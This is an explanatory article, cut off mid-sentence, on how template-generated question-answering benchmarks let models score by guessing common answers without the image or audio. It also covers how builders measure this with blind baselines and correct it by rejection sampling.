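# Answer priors in generated question-answering benchmarks: how models score by guessing from the template, and how benchmark builders try to stop it

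## How question templates make answers guessable

A question-answering benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. For many benchmarks about images, sound or video, a program writes the questions by filling in the blanks in templates such as "How many [colour] things are there?" It works out each answer from a written description of the picture or recording. This method is cheap and can produce almost any number of questions, with answers as accurate as the descriptions. But builders keep finding that, for many templates, one answer is far more common than the others, so a model that has learned the most common answer can score well without using the picture or recording.

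A *template* is a stock sentence with blanks, called *slots*. The *input* is the image, clip or passage that a question is about. The *answer prior* is how often each answer is correct within a group of questions, regardless of the input. When some answers are correct much more often than others, a model can often guess the right one without using the input.

### From annotated input to finished question

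*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest account of the pipeline, which it uses to build a dataset of questions about computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders. The generator first creates a scene of three to ten objects, each with a random shape, size, material, colour and position. It stores the scene as a structured list, called the scene graph, and renders the picture from that. Then it picks a template, which consists of a sentence and a small program with the same slots. If the generator puts "red" in the colour slot and leaves the material slot empty, the sentence becomes "How many red things are there?" and the program takes every object in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. The generator gets the answer by running this program on the scene graph, without using the picture. Ninety such question families, with about four phrasings each, gave nearly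 a million questions on 100,000 images.

The generator also has to reject some questions. CLEVR, for example, rejects "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" when a scene has two such cubes, because the question then has no single answer. Rejecting questions changes which answers remain in the benchmark.

Real photographs and videos need annotations before templates can generate questions about them. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, generated 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs, starting from an earlier project's labels for the objects in each photograph, their attributes and their relations. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, similarly used 288 videos of indoor scenes and their 3D scans to generate VSI-Bench, which has over 5,000 questions about counts, sizes, distances and directions. In *EMemBench* (2026), a test of how well game-playing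 AI agents remember what happened to them, each template is a small program that selects moments from the game, writes the question and computes the answer from the game's own signals.

### Why evenly filled slots give uneven answers

A generator that treats all slot values alike still usually produces an uneven spread of answers.

Take DAQA, an audio benchmark from Fayek and Johnson (2019), in *Temporal Reasoning via Audio Question Answering*. Each clip strings together five to twelve sounds of 20 types, such as a dog barking or a phone ringing. One template reads "Was there a [sound] immediately after the door slamming?" Suppose a clip contains one door slam, and the generator fills the slot with each of the 20 types in turn. At most one sound comes immediately after the slam. So at most one of the 20 questions has the answer "yes", and at least 19 have the answer "no":

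share of "no" ≥ 19/20 = 95%

The true share of "no" answers is a little higher, because all 20 answers are "no" when the slam is the last sound in the clip. In a clip of eight sounds, with the slam equally likely to fall anywhere, "yes" is correct for 7/8 × 1/20 of the questions, or about 4.4%. A model that always answers "no" to this template scores about 96% without using the audio. Fayek and Johnson noticed the bias towards "no", and their generator rejects surplus questions to correct it.

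That generator gives every slot value the same chance, and every answer is correct. The answers are still skewed because each question is about something specific, and few specific things are true of any one input. Adding slots increases the skew. CLEVR's objects come in 96 combinations (three shapes, two sizes, two materials, eight colours), and no scene holds more than ten objects. If the slots in "Is there a [size] [colour] [material] [shape]?" were filled evenly, the answer would be "no" at least 86 times in 96.

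Drawing the slot values from the input's own annotations skews the answers the other way. If the generator only asks about objects that are present, every "is there" question has the answer "yes". Hudson and Manning had to compute decoys, which are plausible but absent objects and attributes, to get any "no" answers to such questions. *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA* (Liu, Dong and Zhang, 2023) found a lean towards "yes" in a released benchmark of questions about videos of musical performances. For the template that asks whether a given instrument appears in the video, 78.4% of the answers were "yes". For the one that asks which instrument sounds first or last, 74% were "simultaneously". The paper counted a template as biased if one answer made up more than 60% of the answers to a two-answer template, or more than 50% for a template with more possible answers. By this measure, 15 of the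 33 templates were biased.

A filter that looks sensible can make answers easier to guess. VSI-Bench has the template "How many [category](s) are in this room?", and its generator leaves out any category with only one object in the room, since those questions seemed too easy. But when a room has more than one object of a category, it usually has exactly two. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, reports that "2" is the right answer to 53% of VSI-Bench's counting questions.

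### Chance and the per-template mode score

Two numbers show how far a benchmark is open to this kind of guessing. Let w be a template's share of all the questions, k the number of valid answers to it, and p the share of its questions that have its most frequent answer. Then, summing over templates:

chance = Σ w × (1/k)

per-template mode score = Σ w × p

Chance is the expected score from picking uniformly at random among the valid answers. The per-template mode score is the score from always giving each template's most common answer. A hypothetical audio benchmark with 1,000 questions and two templates shows how much the two can differ.

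| Template | Questions | w | Valid answers | k | Commonest answer | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a [sound] immediately after the door slamming? | 600 | 0.6 | yes, no | 2 | no | 0.95 |
| How many times did you hear a [sound]? | 400 | 0.4 | 0 to 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.45 |

Suppose 60% of a benchmark's questions come from a template with two possible answers and 40% from a template with five. Random guessing scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/5 = 38%. If the most common answer is correct 95% of the time for the first template and 45% for the second, always giving that answer scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 75%. A model that scores 78% has about twice the score of random guessing, but only three points more than a lookup table that stores the most common answer for each template.

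The mode score depends a good deal on the question group, meaning the set of questions whose answers are counted together. If the invented benchmark is treated as a single group, the best constant answer is "no", which scores only 57%. Groups smaller than a template can reveal even more guessable answers. For example, suppose the template "What colour is the [object]?" has 100 questions about tomatoes, 90 of them with the answer "red", and 100 about bananas, 90 of them with the answer "yellow". The template as a whole looks fairly balanced, with no answer above 45%, but splitting it by slot value gives a mode score of 90%. Splitting a group can never lower the score, because each part's most common answer does at least as well on that part as the whole group's most common answer.

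CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, while a bookcase was closer in none of the 42 that mentioned one. Splitting questions into very small groups makes the mode score, the score from always guessing a group's most common answer, meaningless, because a group with one question always scores 100%. Taking the most common answers from the training questions and scoring them on the test questions, as Fayek and Johnson did, avoids most of this problem.

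Benchmarks often give partial credit for numerical answers that are close to correct, which raises the score a model can get by always guessing the same number. VSI-Bench uses mean relative accuracy, in which a guess is checked against ten tolerances, from within 50% of the true value down to within 5%, and the score is the fraction of checks passed. A guess of 2 when the true value is 3 is off by a third, so it passes four of the ten checks and scores 0.4. With this partial credit, always answering "2" on the counting questions scores 62.1 out of 100, although 2 is exactly right on only 53% of them.

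In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) define the baseline as the expected score of the best constant answer. They compute it separately for each question type, because counts mostly stay below ten while success rates run from 0 to 100. Their benchmark has 1,500 questions that require following a changing scene through a video. Constant answers score 37.8, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4. No open-weight model reached 37.8, while people scored 90.5. Uniform guessing on the multiple-choice questions scores 26.1, and a reader with only that figure for comparison would have credited most of these models with using some visual information.

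### Where the guessable answers come from

Brown and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shortcut that let a model answer without the image. A model can learn statistical shortcuts from regularities in a benchmark's questions and answers, while knowledge-based shortcuts rely on what a language model already knows. Statistical shortcuts have two different origins, so there are three sources to consider in all.

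The generator's sampling caused the skew in the door-slamming template and the surplus of twos. The builder's choices about slot values and exclusions produced this skew, and different choices would have produced a different one.

Regularities in the world also make answers guessable. Hudson and Manning give the example that most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. A generator that samples photographs and objects without bias will still reproduce these regularities, because the photographs contain them. Johnson and colleagues avoided this in CLEVR by giving objects random attributes, so that outside knowledge could not help. This works for rendered images of simple shapes, but a set of photographs in which half the tomatoes were green would not represent real tomatoes.

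Finally, a language model can answer some questions from what it learned in pretraining. Brown and colleagues point out that "How tall is the refrigerator?" can be answered from memorised appliance dimensions. Yang and colleagues found that on VSI-Bench's object-size questions, models without the video did significantly better than the most-frequent-answer baseline, probably because of common sense learned in pretraining. On MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark that does not rely on templates, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image.

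The sources of answer priors overlap somewhat. A model can learn a fact about refrigerators from pretraining or from the benchmark's own answer counts, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues report a template that asks whether the sound comes from the instrument on screen, and "yes" is correct for 90% of its questions. That presumably reflects a fact about the world, that videos tend to come with their own soundtracks, but a builder can still change it by swapping the audio.

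The discussion below focuses mainly on the generator's sampling, because builders control this source most directly and have the annotations and programs needed to measure and undo its effects. The other two sources matter mostly because they limit what evening out the answers can achieve.

### What is at stake

CLEVR's name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. A benchmark score that seems to show perception may similarly come from guessing.

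An answer prior can also put models in the wrong order. On VSI-Bench's counting questions, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 74.0 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.3, which is lower than the score for always answering "2". On the rebuilt questions in *ReVSI*, Qwen scored 46.9 and Gemini 60.1. The rebuild also corrected faulty annotations and matched the answers to the frames that each model received, so the answer prior does not explain the whole reversal, though it probably contributed.

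Work on other benchmarks suggests that guessing is widespread, though templates are only part of the cause. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) reports that most audio-language models keep over 60% of their accuracy without audio. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, across six visual benchmarks without the images. These ratios overstate the problem, since a model that scores 50% on four-option questions would keep half its accuracy by picking at random, but 70–80% is still high.

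Giving a template many possible fillings protects against memorising particular questions, but it doesn't change how often each answer is correct. The door-slamming template has an enormous number of clips, and the clip always determines the answer, yet the answer is still "no" 95% of the time. Builders of template benchmarks sometimes argue that their templates have too many possible fillings for any model to learn. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about sensor readings from industrial machines, uses this argument as its main defence, together with the point that the sensor data always determine the answer. It also replaces the readings with noise to check for templates that are answerable from their wording.

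The problem grows when developers train on questions from the same generator, because the training questions carry the same priors as the test. Brown and colleagues found that such training raised a model's score almost as much without the video as with it. *ReVSI* shows what a model can learn this way. It asked models to count objects in a completely black video, where the only right answer is zero. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, was right 99.8% of the time. VST-7B, a version of the same model with extra training on spatial questions, was right 0.4% of the time and almost always reported objects that weren't there. Most of the specialised models in the comparison had learned from data made the VSI-Bench way, which probably gave them little practice at answering "zero", so some of the drop in accuracy may come from a narrow habit of giving nonzero counts.

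## Measuring the score a model can reach without the input

A builder can calculate chance and the per-template mode score from the list of questions and answers alone. Those two numbers don't account for answers that a model can guess from the slot values, the wording of the answer options, or facts that a language model learned before the benchmark existed. To include these, builders give a model the question and any answer options without the input and count its correct answers. Researchers call a model tested this way a *blind model*, even when the missing input is a sound recording (older papers say "question-only"). Its score is the *blind score*, and the *gap* is a model's score with the input minus its score without it.

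### Baselines from weakest to strongest

A blind score means little without weaker baselines beside it, since each one accounts for part of the guessing.

| Baseline | What it uses | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The number of valid answers to each question | The floor |
| Overall most frequent answer | Answer counts for the whole benchmark | A lean towards one answer everywhere |
| Per-template mode | Answer counts for each template | Skews that come with a question pattern |
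| Mode per template and slot value | Answer counts for each filling of a template | Skews tied to a particular object, colour or sound |
| Blind model trained on the training split | Question text, plus many answered questions from the same generator | Patterns across several slots, the wording and the options |
| Pretrained blind model, no extra training | Question text and general knowledge | Facts learned in pretraining |
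| Blind model cross-validated on the test set | All of the above, plus the answers to other test questions | Quirks of the particular questions in the release |

The order of these baselines is only approximate. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have the possible answers "yes" and "no", the other half have "left" and "right", and all four answers are equally common. Picking at random between each question's two options scores 50%, while giving one answer to everything scores 25%. A pretrained model can also do worse than a table of answer counts. On VSI-Bench, which is built from indoor videos, Brown and colleagues measured 24.7 for the language model Qwen2-7B without the video, against 34.0 for always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. Qwen2-7B had no access to the benchmark's answer counts, and general knowledge is little help in guessing how many chairs are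 in a particular room.

A model can learn the answer counts by training on questions from the same generator. Builders have run this check without the input since at least 2016, when CLEVR's did, and it needs only a training split. For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues generated their own split of 10,000 questions, using the benchmark's templates and rooms outside the test. Training on these questions raised the test score of LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that accepts video, from 36.7 to 57.1. Without the video, the same training raised it from 25.9 to 44.7, a gain almost as large.

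### Why a finer group never hurts the guesser

Splitting a group of questions, as each finer row of counts does, never lowers the mode score, and the proof is short.

Take a group of questions, and let c(a) be the number whose answer is a. The best single guess is the most common answer, a\*, which gets c(a\*) questions right. Now split the group into parts, and let cᵢ(a) be the number of questions in part i whose answer is a. The guesser can pick a new answer for each part, so the number right is the sum of each part's largest count. No part's largest count is smaller than its count of a\*. Therefore

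Σᵢ maxₐ cᵢ(a) ≥ Σᵢ cᵢ(a\*) = c(a\*)

The two sides are equal only if a\* is a most common answer in every part.

How much the split helps depends on the template. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions of the form "Was the [sound A] louder than the [sound B]?", and exactly half have the answer "yes". In half of the questions, the first sound is typically the louder one, as with thunder and a whisper, and 90% of these have the answer "yes". In the other half, the quieter sound comes first, and only 10% have the answer "yes". The per-template mode score is 50%, the same as chance, but a guesser who reads the slots can answer "yes" to the first kind and "no" to the second, and score 90%.

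Checking one slot at a time can miss answers that are predictable from the pair of sounds. A dog's bark is usually louder than a whisper and quieter than thunder, so questions that begin with a bark could split evenly between "yes" and "no" while the answer for each pair remains easy to guess. Balancing the answers for every pair also balances the template as a whole, but balancing only the template can leave the pairs predictable.

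For numerical answers, a model can guess the average for each slot value instead of the most frequent answer. On VSI-Bench's template about the length of an object's longest side, always giving the same number scores 29.9. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees, on features such as the average size of each kind of object in other questions. It scored 61.4 without seeing any video, and nearly all of its accuracy came from the average size. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so "90" is a good answer to any question about a dishwasher's longest side. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so their average is a much less useful guess.

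### Counting answers on the questions being scored

Mode scores are inflated not only in groups of one question, where they are always 100%, but also in larger groups, because one answer is nearly always more common than the others by chance.

Imagine a generator that decides every yes/no answer with a fair coin, and a group of ten questions. Five of each answer is the single likeliest outcome, but it happens only about a quarter of the time. In all other cases one answer has a majority, and a mode score that takes the majority from those same ten questions counts it as guessable. For an even number of questions n, the expected share of the more common answer is

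1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the questions. For n = 10 this is 1/2 + 252/2048, or 62.3%. It is 75% for two questions, 54.0% for 100 and 51.3% for 1,000. So a builder who splits 1,000 fair questions into 100 groups of ten will see a mode score of about 62%, even though no real guesser could beat 50% on new questions. That builder might then throw out good questions to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

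The error grows with the number of possible answers. If two questions each have five equally likely answers, their answers match a fifth of the time, and the mode score is then 100%. Otherwise it is 50%. The average is 60%, three times the true figure of 20%.

Taking the modes from the training questions, as Fayek and Johnson did, avoids this. Without a training split, the builder can divide the test questions into parts, called *folds*, and take the modes for each fold from the other folds. This can push the score below chance if the builder has already balanced the answers exactly. Suppose a group has five "yes" and five "no" answers, and each fold is a single question. If the answer to the left-out question is "yes", most of the remaining nine answers are "no", so the guess is wrong. The same happens when the answer is "no", so the score is 0%. Larger folds reduce the effect, but a mode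 score slightly below chance on a newly balanced benchmark is nothing to worry about.

Another way to estimate how much of a score comes from group size is to shuffle the answers among a template's questions many times, recompute the mode score after each shuffle, and compare the average with the real score. Shuffling breaks any link between slot values and answers but keeps the group sizes, so the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled average reflects a genuine pattern.

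### Pretrained models without the input

Blind tests of pretrained models find questions whose wording gives away the answer, which answer counts cannot detect. For example, *MMAU*, a multiple-choice test about speech, sounds and music, asks about the source of a "moo" sound, and a language model can pick the cow without a recording. Blind tests have found many such questions in audio benchmarks.

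López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, gave three text-only language models the questions and options from MMAU. The best of them, gemma-3-27B, scored 48.3%, which is 22.6 points above random choice. It beat two older models that had the recordings, SALMONN (33.7%) and Qwen-Audio-Chat (43.1%). The other two text-only models scored 34.8% and 37.5%, so a builder who tested only one of those would have badly underestimated the score a model can reach without the audio. On MMAR, a benchmark with more complex mixtures of sounds, gemma-3-27B scored less than three points above random choice.

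The paper also found that the longest option was correct in about 45% of the samples. Always picking the longest option is a baseline worth adding for any multiple-choice benchmark, whether people or models wrote the options. Always picking the first option, or always the second, is also easy to check.

A text-only model's score may still understate how well an audio model can guess. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* compared eight audio models, run without audio, with the language models they were built from. On MMAU, where chance is 25%, the audio models averaged 44.6% and the original language models 37.4%. Audio training seems to have made the models better at guessing, possibly because the training questions resembled those in the benchmark. The fairest blind score for a multimodal model is therefore its own score without the input, with a plain language model's score as a useful second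 figure.

Some models won't run without an input. For its 960 questions about images, *HumanVQA* (2026) sent only the question to models that accept text alone and added a plain grey picture for the rest. Accuracy was 49–60%, against 57–94% with the real images. A blank input can still affect the answer. A good model given thirty seconds of silence and asked "Was there a dog barking?" should answer "no", so its score depends on how often "no" is the stored answer. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* left the audio out entirely because earlier work had found that silence disturbs a model's output whatever the question.

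The prompt matters at least as much. *ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only models on 1,000 items about recordings in Spanish, where random guessing scores 23.05%. Qwen3-4B scored 41.0%. Gemma-4-31B, a much larger model, scored 23.8%, which is close to chance, but it refused to answer 53% of the items, sometimes asking for the recording, and the scoring counted every refusal as wrong. It was right on about half of the items it answered. Those were probably easier to guess, but 23.8% still understates how often the answer can be guessed from the text. Builders who want to measure guessing should tell the model to always choose an answer, and should report how many responses contained none.

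*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 522 human-written questions about photographs and video clips, uses the opposite instruction. Its blind prompt tells the model to admit when it lacks the information and not to guess. GPT-6-astra, the best of the 25 models tested, scored 53.6% with the pictures and clips and 6.6% without them. The instruction may have lowered the blind score somewhat, but the model still guessed on many questions. It got 67 questions right on at least one of three blind attempts, but only 4 on all three. Most of the lucky answers came from questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of another boat or behind it. One question gave its answer away by mentioning a muddy channel and rescue workers and then asking what had caused the channel.

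A blind score that low is hard to match with a template benchmark. Every question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* needs a free-form answer that meets a written checklist, and reviewers rejected about 85% of the questions originally written. Templates mostly produce short answers from a small set, so a blind model gets many right by luck. Comparing the blind score with chance and with the answer counts therefore matters more for template benchmarks.

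A single gap for a whole benchmark can also hide differences between its parts. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) broke the gap down by task on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception. Seeing the image raised the score by 24.4 points on spatial relations but lowered it by 14.1 on judging the relative reflectance of surfaces, where the blind score came purely from guessing and reasoning about the image led the model away from the lucky answer. On the tasks with several images, the gap was only 1.8 points because the model failed to use several images at once. With images, 44.5% of its responses contained no readable answer, compared with 1.7% without. This small gap was therefore not evidence that the questions were easy to guess, as a small gap normally would be. A builder should check for unreadable answers first, then look at the gap for each template separately.

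### The Test-set Stress-Test

A pretrained blind model can only use what it has already learned, so it can't discover skews such as VSI-Bench's surplus of twos or the fact that books in CV-Bench are nearly always the closer object. Training on a separate split reveals many such patterns, but it may miss those that arose when the builder picked the final test questions, and most recent benchmarks have no training split. In November 2025 Brown and colleagues proposed the Test-set Stress-Test, which looks for patterns in the test set itself.

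1. Divide the test questions at random into five folds.
2. Take Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't process images, and train it on four of the folds. The training material is only the question text, the options and the correct answers. The training method (LoRA) adjusts a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model as it was.
3. Score the trained model on the fifth fold. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the mean relative accuracy of the model's answer.
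4. Repeat with each fold held out in turn, starting again from the original model. Every question then has a score from a model that didn't train on it. This is the question's bias score, s(x).
5. Average the bias scores to get a score for the whole benchmark.
6. Score the original, untrained Qwen2-7B on the same questions in the same way, and subtract.

The subtraction in the last step separates the two kinds of shortcut. The untrained score measures how well Qwen2-7B answers from general knowledge, and the difference measures how much it gains from training on the other test questions. The procedure takes 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

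| Benchmark | Untrained | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. The two benchmarks that use templates have by far the largest gains. MMMU, which uses exam-style questions, has no gain, so GPT-4o's 52.3% there without the images presumably comes from general knowledge, which evening out the answers would not change.

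Training on the other folds can reveal patterns that an ordinary blind test misses. The untrained Qwen2-7B scores 24.2 on MMStar, whose builders selected questions that need the image. That is about the level of chance, and close to the 25.5 the same model scores on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training on the other folds raises the score by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. A developer who trains on similar questions could therefore use patterns in VSI-Bench that were out of reach for the untrained model.

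Cross-validation trains on test answers, which no honest developer would do, but it seems to give a reasonable idea of what training on the generator's output would achieve, at least for VSI-Bench. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 44.7 blind after training on 10,000 questions from outside the test, and Qwen2-7B scored 42.7 after training on the other folds of the test. The match may be partly luck, because the models and the scoring of multiple-choice questions differ.

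The gains depend on details of the scoring, and the CV-Bench gain is unstable. Many of the untrained model's answers on CV-Bench began with a word where the scoring expected an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave these answers the credit of a random guess. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points, but part of that would come from learning to answer in the right format. Rerunning the procedure gives CV-Bench gains anywhere between 13 and 18 points. On MMMU, scoring by how often the model's top answer is correct, instead of by probabilities, changes the gain from −0.7 to +5.4, which is about the gain on MMStar. A gain of about five points is therefore best read as small, but the difference between 5 and 18 is large enough to remain under any of these scoring choices.

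The paper has also changed since November 2025. Brown and colleagues' project page still gives the figures from the first version, in which training raised the score on VSI-Bench from 25.0 to 56.4 and on CV-Bench from 40.1 to 73.4. Quoted gains of "more than 30 points" come from that version. The revised gains are a little over half as large on VSI-Bench and well under half as large on CV-Bench.

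#### Folds that share a scene

Random folds let a model learn facts about individual videos as well as about the templates. VSI-Bench has several questions about each scene. If a blind model learns from one question in the training folds that the clock appears after the sofa, it can use this to answer another question about the order of objects in the same video. A model trained only on other rooms doesn't have this advantage.

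Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with all the questions about a scene in the same fold. Their random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, and most of the drop came from questions about the order in which objects appear. The trained language model's gain hardly changed, from 17.9 points to 17.0. The skews in counts and object sizes come from the templates, so they remain however the questions are grouped. Reporting scores both with and without grouping is sensible because the difference measures how much questions about the same input help a model guess each other's answers.

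Computing statistics by hand, as the random forest requires, can introduce another leak. It is easy to write a feature such as "how often the correct answer occurs with this pair of objects", which uses the correct answer to the question the model is trying to predict. The revised paper excludes all such features and gives a simple test for them, which is to shuffle the answers in the held-out fold and check that none of that fold's feature values change.

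Brown and colleagues then used the bias scores to decide which VSI-Bench questions to remove. The procedure gives a lower bound on the score a model can reach without the input, because a stronger model might find more patterns in the same questions. A small gain is therefore only weak evidence that a benchmark is safe.

### Hiding the question instead of the input

These baselines all remove the input and keep the question. The reverse check removes the question instead, and asks the model to choose among the answer options using only the input. It finds questions where only one option fits the picture. Suppose a photograph shows a tram, and the options are "tram", "submarine", "helicopter" and "canoe". A model can pick "tram" without seeing the question, so the question tests recognition at most, even if its author meant it to require reasoning.

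Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, tested models without the image and without the question on a benchmark about Polish language and culture. People wrote all the questions by hand and reviewed any that models could often answer without the image or without the question. On the multiple-choice questions, six leading model configurations scored between 4.4% and 29.1% without the image. Without the question, they scored between 39.5% and 56.0%, only 5 to 17 points lower than with both. A model had to pick the right option each time as the options were shifted through every position, so random guessing scored 0.38%.

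This benchmark would easily have passed an ordinary blind test, which withholds the picture. Most of the clues to its multiple-choice answers came from how the options matched the picture. The other formats gave far fewer clues. Without the question, the models got none of the open-ended questions right and about half of the yes/no questions, which is chance.

Testing a model without the question is useful for template benchmarks mainly when the generator also chooses the incorrect options. If it chooses objects that aren't in the image, the correct option is the only one present, and a model that can recognise objects can answer without the question. Taking the incorrect options from the same scene removes that clue. Templates whose answers are always "yes" or "no" don't have this weakness, because the options are the same for every image.

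*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) runs each multiple-choice question under four conditions: with everything, without the question, without the image, and with only the options. A model that does well with only the options is using some oddity in how the builder wrote the wrong ones, such as their length. If the score without the image is too high, the builder can use the options-only score to decide whether to fix the options or the question first.

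### Correcting the comparison for chance

The share of its accuracy that a model "keeps" without the input (its blind score divided by its score with the input) includes lucky guesses. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the luck from both scores first. Their *chance-corrected blind retention* is

retention = (blind score − c) / (score with the image − c)

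where c is the average of 1/k over multiple-choice questions with k options, and zero for questions that need a free-form answer. A retention of 0 means that the blind model does no better than chance. A retention of 1 means that the image adds nothing.

Correcting for chance can change how two benchmarks compare. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, on BLINK and on the multiple-choice part of *MathVerse*, a set of maths problems with diagrams. The model scored 49.3% on BLINK with the image and 40.9% without it, and 46.5% and 39.4% on MathVerse. The plain ratios of the score without the image to the score with it are 0.83 and 0.85, which suggests that the benchmarks leak about equally. But chance is 37.7% on BLINK and only 26.0% on MathVerse, and the corrected retention is 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse. Most of the model's score without images on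 BLINK was luck, while the text of the MathVerse problems gave away many of the answers.

Correcting for chance also lowers the share of their scores that audio models keep without the input. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* tests eight models, which average 68.6% on MMAU with audio and 44.6% without it, a plain ratio of 65%. With chance at 25%, the corrected retention is about 45%. On MMAR, the models average 56.5% with audio and 34.2% without it, which gives a plain ratio of about 61% and a corrected one of 29%.

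The retention on MMAR depends heavily on c, the chance score. The paper puts c at 25%, but López, Kesiraju and Luque put it at 33.0%, because some of the questions have only two options. With c at 33.0%, retention drops to about 5%, and the models' blind answers look hardly better than random ones. Ye and colleagues had a similar problem with HallusionBench, whose questions have yes/no answers. Retention is 0.79 if they treat the questions as free-form and set c to zero, but −0.26 if they set c to 0.5. Benchmark builders should therefore compute c for each question from its actual number of options, and publish it with the scores.

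The formula also breaks down when a model barely beats chance with the input, because the denominator is then close to zero. InternVL3-9B scored 2.6 points above chance on one set of multiple-choice questions, and its retention was −2.4, with a 95% interval from −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored below chance on the same questions, so it has no retention value. The uncertainty is large even on an ordinary small benchmark. On MMVP, which has 300 two-option questions, the retention of Qwen2.5-VL-3B is exactly 0, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.34.

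On template benchmarks, the retention can be too low if the blind model has not learned how often each answer occurs. In the invented audio benchmark used earlier, chance is 38%, the per-template mode score is 75%, and a model with the audio scores 78%. A blind model that has never seen the answer counts might score close to 38%, which gives a retention near zero and makes the benchmark look sound. A blind model that has learned each template's most common answer scores 75%, and the retention is (75 − 38) / (78 − 38), or 0.93. The blind score in the formula should therefore come from a model trained on the generator's own questions or on the other folds of the test.

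## Rejecting questions during generation to even out the answers

A builder who finds that a template's answers are easy to guess can change the generator so that the answers come out more evenly. The generator works out each answer before it adds the question to the benchmark, so it can keep a running count of the answers so far and turn down a question whose answer is already too common. This is a kind of *rejection sampling*, which means generating candidates and discarding some so that the rest follow a chosen distribution. (Hudson and Manning thinned GQA's questions after generating all of them.)

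For each candidate question, the generator counts the accepted questions in the same group that have the same answer. If the count is within a limit, it accepts the question. If not, it tries filling the template differently, and if no filling works, it moves on to another template. Builders have to choose which questions to group together and how to set the limit.

A stricter limit costs more candidates. Suppose a template has k possible answers, and the rarest one makes up a share q of the candidates. To end up with equal numbers, the generator has to cut every other answer down to the level of the rarest, so it keeps

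share kept = k × q

For the door-slamming template, where "yes" is right about 5% of the time, the generator keeps 2 × 5% = 10% of candidates. Discarding the rest matters little when each candidate takes only a short program run on stored annotations. But if a counting template has 11 possible answers and the rarest comes up once in 10,000 candidates, the generator keeps about one candidate in 900. Rejection can't balance an answer that never comes up. In practice, builders accept some unevenness.

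### COCO-QA's limit on each answer

An early rule of this kind comes from COCO-QA, a 2015 benchmark that turns captions of photographs into questions. From the caption "A man is riding a horse", a program produces the question "What is the man riding?" and the answer "horse". Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015), in *Supplementary Materials for "Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering"*, first drop the answers that occur too rarely. They then go through the remaining questions one at a time. If count(a) is the number of questions accepted so far with answer a, the chance of accepting another is

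1, if count(a) ≤ K

exp(−(count(a) − K) / K₂), otherwise

with K = 100 and K₂ = 200. While the count for "horse" is 100 or less, every new question with that answer gets in. When the count is 300, the next one has a 37% chance, and at 500 it has a 14% chance.

This slows a common answer down but never stops it. Once the count has reached c, it takes about exp((c − K)/K₂) further candidates with the same answer to get one more accepted. Adding these up shows that N candidates with the same answer leave roughly

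K + K₂ × ln(1 + (N − K)/K₂)

accepted questions, for N above K. So 300 candidates leave about 239 questions, 1,000 leave 441, and 10,000 leave 884. An answer that was 100 times as common as another can still be about nine times as common after the rule has done its work.

The rule also counts each answer across the whole benchmark, whatever the question. Suppose the captions yield 10,000 questions that begin "How many" and have the answer "two", 1,000 with the answer "three", 300 with "four" and 100 with "five". Always guessing "two" would score 88% on these questions before the rule and still score 53% after it, even though the rule removes most of the surplus "two" answers. Limiting the total number of "horse" answers also doesn't control which questions they answer, so "horse" can remain the usual answer to "What is the man riding?"

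### CLEVR's rule, traced by hand

CLEVR's generator counts answers separately for each of its 90 question families, where a family is a template and its alternative phrasings. Johnson and colleagues wanted answers spread roughly evenly within each family, because questions in a family share their wording and a model can learn which answers usually go with it.

An early version of the generator, which CLEVR's first author posted online under his username jcjohnson, contains the rule. Before accepting a question, the script looks at how many questions in the family already have its answer. It rejects the question if that number is

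- more than 1.1 times the second-highest count in the family, or
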